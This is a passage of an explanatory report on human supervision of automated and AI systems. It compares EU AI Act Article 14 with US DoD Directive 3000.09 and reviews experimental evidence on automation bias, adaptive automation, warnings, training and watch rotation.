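Lawmakers and officials have relied on human supervision without settling how well the supervisor must perform. Two prominent examples are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The two rules apply to different kinds of work, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

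| | AI Act, Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI, including some systems for hiring, credit and medical devices | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| What people must be able to do | Understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
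| Must a person approve every action? | Not in general | Not in general |
| Position in December 2026 | Does not yet apply | Update due by early September 2026 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues object that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at every decision. The evidence on complacency supports them, since the volunteers who missed the computer's failures had been told to supervise it. Warning people about automation bias may make them more careful, but it doesn't give busy people more time to check.

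Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently rejects 40 percent of false matches and 2 percent of true ones, together they reject 64 percent of the false matches and about 4 percent of the true ones. The rule therefore prevents more false identifications but also causes more missed ones. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because two people who look at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake.

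These requirements were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. VdA, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach has not changed.

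The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to choose every target. It defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

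One exemption from this senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks. Air defence crews have the least time to judge a target during such attacks. The exemption makes sense because the attacks are fast, but the directive's most demanding review may therefore not apply where supervision is hardest.

The directive addresses several causes of the accidents described earlier. It requires displays to show the system's status, which actions the operator has to perform, and which the system will perform. Such a display might have kept the Patriot officer from believing he was only preparing his launchers. The directive also requires training and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

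"Appropriate" judgement has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the commander's original decision still covers an attack on each tank.

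The directive may also have changed already, or may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

Other documents point towards less direct control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance, revised in April 2026, under which "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" would replace systems in which a person initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Those statements can both be true if the guidance describes only the future. But having a person monitor actions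 instead of starting them is much like switching a weapon from approval mode to veto mode.

Neither Article 14 nor the directive sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, though the directive requires a senior official to set minimum reliability thresholds for the machines. An organisation could therefore comply with either rule by providing a trained person, a clear display and a way to stop the system, even if that person makes the result worse.

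Finding out whether a human supervisor improves the result would require records of what the machine recommended, what the person did and which was right. Some military projects may not keep these records. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

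## Changes to interfaces, task sharing and training

An organisation that keeps a human supervisor can try to improve supervision by changing when the machine helps, which steps it takes over, what it displays, how operators train and how many of them share the work. Most of these changes also take up some of the operator's attention, so a fair test has to measure their effect on the operator's other work.

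### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation takes over a task when the operator is struggling and hands it back when the load falls. It could correct clumsy automation by helping when the operator is busy, and preserve skill by having the operator do more by hand at quieter times. Deciding when to switch is the hard part. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds of trigger.

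| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An attack begins, so the aircraft's defences switch on | Designers must foresee the event, and some operators may be coping well |
| Performance | The operator misses several changes on a map | The computer has to know what the operator should have done |
| Physiological signs | Heart rate or brain activity suggests high workload | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
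| Model of the operator | Software predicts that this part of the mission will be too busy | A prediction for the average person may be wrong for this one |
| Combination | Performance drops and heart rate rises | The operator may find the switches hard to predict |

Early experiments tested whether switching back and forth between manual and automated control does any harm. The 1992 Navy report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes one, separate from its complacency experiment. In it, 24 adults steered with a joystick, watched gauges and managed fuel. They did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, a computer did one task for 18 of them, while the other six did something unrelated. Then everyone did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times.

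People steered better when the computer took over monitoring the gauges or managing the fuel, and they monitored the gauges better when it took over one of the other tasks. Fuel management also improved, but not significantly. Taking a task back did not cause lasting harm to performance. But the benefits generally shrank with practice, and participants reported only a quarter to a half of the small deviations that occurred while the computer was running a task. The experiment shows that people can tolerate a switch every ten minutes, but because the switches came at fixed times, it doesn't show whether a machine can choose the right moment for one.

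Handing a task back to people for a short time can also make them watch the machine more carefully afterward. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), volunteers did the joystick and fuel tasks for three half-hour sessions while a computer monitored the engine. For the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the computer's failures. One group then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes, and another group did so only if they had been performing poorly. After the computer took over again, both groups caught significantly more of its failures.

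This is one of the few remedies for complacency that work during the job. It takes ten minutes of extra work, which a pilot could do while cruising but not just before landing. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the volunteers handed the engine back, so it can't show how often they would need another turn.

### Supervising a drone and a ground vehicle

The 2009 experiment tested a performance trigger with 16 young adults, who supervised a drone and a robot ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets that the drone had found, directed the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever a symbol moved on the map. In the fixed condition, software always took over target identification halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes.

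| In the second half of the mission | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Reported workload for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation helped. Adaptive automation did significantly better than fixed automation on map changes and workload, but not on the questions.

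Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this extra gain to giving people help only when they needed it. But the software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed ones, so participants received almost identical help in both conditions. Leaving the software off in four missions can hardly explain a gain of 15 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that automating one task improved performance on the others, but weak evidence that adapting the timing helped. The software also never handed the task back, so participants experienced only the takeover, which is the easier half of adaptive automation.

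### When a switch adds work

When a task switches unexpectedly between the operator and the automation, the operator has to notice the change, work out who is now doing what, and pick up or drop the task partway through. If a pilot misses the message that the autopilot has handed back control of the altitude, nobody is controlling it. This extra work is the main objection to adaptive automation, because the switches come when the operator is already busy.

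On average, the benefits seem to outweigh this drawback. Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies in *Teaming With Technology* and found that adaptive automation reduced workload by half a standard deviation (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75) and improved performance by about a third of a standard deviation (0.10 to 0.60). However, some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work and others compared it with fixed automation, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

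Systems triggered by the operator's state, such as signs of high workload, had the largest benefits, and those triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent ones. In some experiments, performance triggers increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that people may worry about the machine taking over whenever they make a mistake.

Johnson recommends that the system show who is in control and why, and let the operator reverse a switch quickly, though this gives the operator one more display to read. Letting the operator decide when to switch avoids surprises, but Kirlik's volunteers showed that a busy person may have no time to set up the automated help. There is almost no evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves skill. Only two of the 35 studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found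 a slight decline.

### Leaving the pilot one step

Designers can avoid unexpected switches between manual and automatic control by permanently dividing a task between person and machine, leaving the person the step that matters most. The psychologist Peter Hancock tested this with 12 pilots in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*. The pilots flew a simulated aircraft along a set path, watched lights and gauges for faults, and attacked targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks without automation.

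The targeting task had three levels of automation. In the manual condition, the pilots found each target, identified it as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and chose and released the matching weapon. In the partial condition, the computer did everything except release the weapon, and the pilot checked its choices before releasing it. In the fully automatic condition, the computer also released the weapon.

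Pilots flew most accurately when targeting was fully automatic, less accurately when it was automatic except for weapon release, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. But they responded to faults faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds) than with full automation (3.81 seconds). Neither time differed significantly from that in the manual condition, and the pilots reported similar workload in all three conditions.

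Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The results support this only partly, since pilots noticed faults half a second sooner when they kept control but flew less accurately. The best reason to leave the release to pilots is so that they can stop a wrong shot, and the experiment could not show how well they do this. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. When it also fired, pilots could only report the mistake afterwards, which they almost always did. Pilots made so few targeting errors that the manual and partial conditions did not differ significantly.

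The pilots had about one target a minute for six minutes, and the three shapes were easy to tell apart. A pilot who had approved hundreds of correct choices might check the next one less carefully. A pilot also needs independent evidence to judge the computer's choice, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked such evidence.

### Removing the display that holds the operator's attention

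People who fixate on one display may not see a warning on another. More warnings may not help, because people still have to look away from the first display to see them. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried briefly removing the picture that people were staring at.

Twenty-three French defence staff operated a real ground robot from a closed room. While they were steering it around a target to read the writing on both sides, the experimenter triggered a low-battery warning and the robot began to drive itself back to base. The battery symbol turned orange, the mode display flashed and the mission status changed to "Back to base". The participants had practised this situation and knew they should let the robot return.

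Eight of the 12 people who had only these warnings kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. For the other 11, the video disappeared for one second and an explanation took its place for three. The video then returned with the explanation over it for another three seconds. All 11 understood what was happening, and 10 let the robot return. The last decided to carry on, thinking enough power was left.

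The effect is large for such a small experiment, but the computer helped the second group in two ways. It removed the video and put a clear explanation where they were already looking. Dehais and colleagues did not test the explanation alone, so a message over the uninterrupted video might have worked just as well. The robot stopped while the computer showed the explanation, so nobody had to steer without a picture.

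If the alarm is false, replacing a display with a warning would hide information the operator needs. The method is therefore safer when it replaces a display for the machine rather than one for the main task. At Cali, replacing the flight computer's screen with "descending, mountains ahead" would have hidden little that the captain needed, but blanking a driver's windscreen would be dangerous.

### Prompts for checking AI output

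Someone reviewing an AI system's work may accept it too readily even when they aren't fixated on anything. A prompt can show the reviewer where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted a serious error in the advice for three of the cases.

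Half of the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each piece of advice, they saw a score and a red, amber or green light. The score was an average from three AI models of different families. Doctors who had these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A coloured light takes little time to read and can direct doctors' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. Like other alarms, it can also miss errors and give false warnings. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green and the doctor may check less than before. Half the cases contained an error, so the trial doesn't show how doctors would respond to red lights after a month in which most had been false alarms. Nor does it show whether the general accuracy figure or the light made the difference.

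Other prompts are questions meant to help reviewers find the problem themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered "what if" questions about changing one of the plan's steps, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

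People who answered questions about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. Answering both kinds didn't help either. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though they were less effective. The paper's analyses also conflict, because after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions appear to have made reviewers less accurate. These results are weak support for making people answer questions before they accept a result.

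Asking people to plan before the AI starts may work better. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 workers write two professional briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, about half used panels where they stated their goals and broke the task into parts. This group wrote better briefs than the others, including the second one, which they wrote without the panels. They had apparently learned to give the AI better instructions.

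These workers also reported a higher mental load after the first brief and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their work was better. A company that chooses its tools by user ratings could therefore remove a feature that works. The experiment measured writing quality, so it doesn't show that the panels would help people find hidden mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to save reviewers' attention for decisions that need it. An agent could have fixed limits on what it may do without approval, and software could check anything that needs no judgement. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review, so that the person sees related changes together. However, the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted passed the automatic checks. An agent that works longer between reviews can also build more on an early mistake, so reviewing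 in batches is best for work that is easy to undo.

### Training people to supervise

Training adds nothing to the operator's screen, but it takes time and people may forget what they learned. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators about what makes supervision go wrong. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission. On average, they ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and uncritical acceptance of its recommendations second to last.

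Many soldiers said the Army had warned them so strongly about the danger that they would not accept the computer's decisions without question. Their confidence is poor evidence that the problem has gone, because the programmers who missed silent defects were confident too. Some highly experienced soldiers were more worried, and thought operators could still rely on the system too much in ways other than the decision to fire. For example, a crew member who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt what it shows.

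Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes:

- measure supervisory skills directly, as well as whether the crew hit the right target
- teach why the system does something, as well as which buttons to press
- teach early on how the operator, the crew and higher command fit together
- use discussions of scenarios to practise predicting the later effects of an action
- teach crews how to share work and communicate before they begin full exercises
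- teach which information gives a crew situation awareness and where it comes from
- train soldiers in one another's jobs before they deploy

The proposals address real gaps, but the paper does not test any of them. Researchers could do so by planting wrong classifications in an exercise and counting how many each crew caught and how many correct classifications it rejected.

The evidence is better for letting people experience failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that volunteers who had seen the spacecraft's diagnostic aid fail checked it more carefully than those who had only been told it could fail, though even the first group did not check everything. The programmers' results also improved after they saw which of their solutions had failed. However, training with too many failures risks making people distrust a good machine and override it when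 it is right.

Regular practice seems to preserve manual skills. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported a test of 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to their routes, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument.

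American regulators have encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low, since hand-flying takes attention from other duties. Hand-flying exercises only some of the skills pilots may need. The pilots in Casner's study had more trouble with navigation than with hand-flying, so they would also have to practise navigating without the map display.

### Shorter watches and more people

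Vigilance can start to decline within half an hour, so the simplest remedy is to have people take turns watching. In Mackworth's wartime research, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their detection rate. Deployed Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to Drzymala and colleagues. Soldiers seldom keep watch for that long in training, which also makes vigilance hard to practise.

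Short watches require more people and more handovers. An operator who needs 15 minutes to understand the situation spends half of a 30-minute watch doing so. The next operator can sit beside the current one for the last few minutes of the watch, but then gets less rest. Short watches therefore suit simple detection, such as looking for a mark on a radar screen, better than following a battle that takes time to understand.

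A dedicated machine operator lets a teammate concentrate, as the navigator does in a Ukrainian drone crew. The benefit disappears if one person has to do both jobs. In a Patriot control station, an officer and an assistant share the supervision, and soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that one of them would inevitably have to cover both roles at times. Someone who doesn't know the other role well may simply accept what the computer recommends.

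Adding a second operator does not guarantee that the automation's work gets checked twice. In 2001 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that pilots working in pairs in a simulator made about as many errors from trusting automation as pilots working alone. Two people need separate duties, such as one handling the machine while the other watches the flight path, and talking to each other takes some of their attention.

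An organisation that has no more people to assign can give each person fewer machines. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with three robotic vehicles detected fewer targets than people with one, and were less likely to finish the mission in time. The limit can change with the situation, so a unit might allow three drones per person in a quiet camp and one during an attack. A programmer could likewise run only as many AI agents as one person can review properly.

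### Remedies that work without a pause

Several of these remedies take seconds or minutes that people in combat may not have. None of the experiments took place during combat, so the judgements below are based on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Can it work without a pause? | Main difficulty in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Failure training and manual practice | Yes, people do it beforehand | The enemy may do something the training left out |
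| More operators or fewer machines each | Yes | Casualties and long operations use up spare people |
| Person keeps the final step | Only with enough time to judge | Many missiles may arrive at once |
| Automation triggered by events | Yes | The enemy may imitate or hide the event |
| Automation triggered by physiological signs | Perhaps | Fear, heat and exertion also raise heart rate |
| Ten minutes of manual monitoring | Only in quiet periods | Nobody knows when the quiet will end |
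| Removing a display | Yes for a secondary screen, rarely for the main view | A false alarm hides what the operator needs |
| A coloured light beside the advice | Yes, if it appears with the advice | Deception may mislead every system that rates it |
| Questions before accepting a result | No | The target may be gone, or may have struck, before the answer |

The robot operators lost their video for four seconds, in which time a fighter flying at 500 knots covers about a kilometre. Questions and reviews can still help with the parts of combat that people plan in advance, such as a drone's route or the rules for when a weapon may fire.

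Adaptive automation, which takes on more work when people are overloaded, could be useful in combat because workload rises so suddenly. In air defence, it is safer to automate the crew's other work than the decision to fire. For example, software could handle routine radio reports or adjust the radar, which could give the crew more time to identify the target. But if a weapon needs the crew's approval to fire, it should not switch to a veto mode, in which it fires unless the crew stops it, just because the crew is overloaded. The crew may be overloaded because the evidence conflicts, and a computer using the same evidence may be wrong as well. The weapon would also now fire if the crew did nothing, and the switch would happen when the crew was most likely to miss it.
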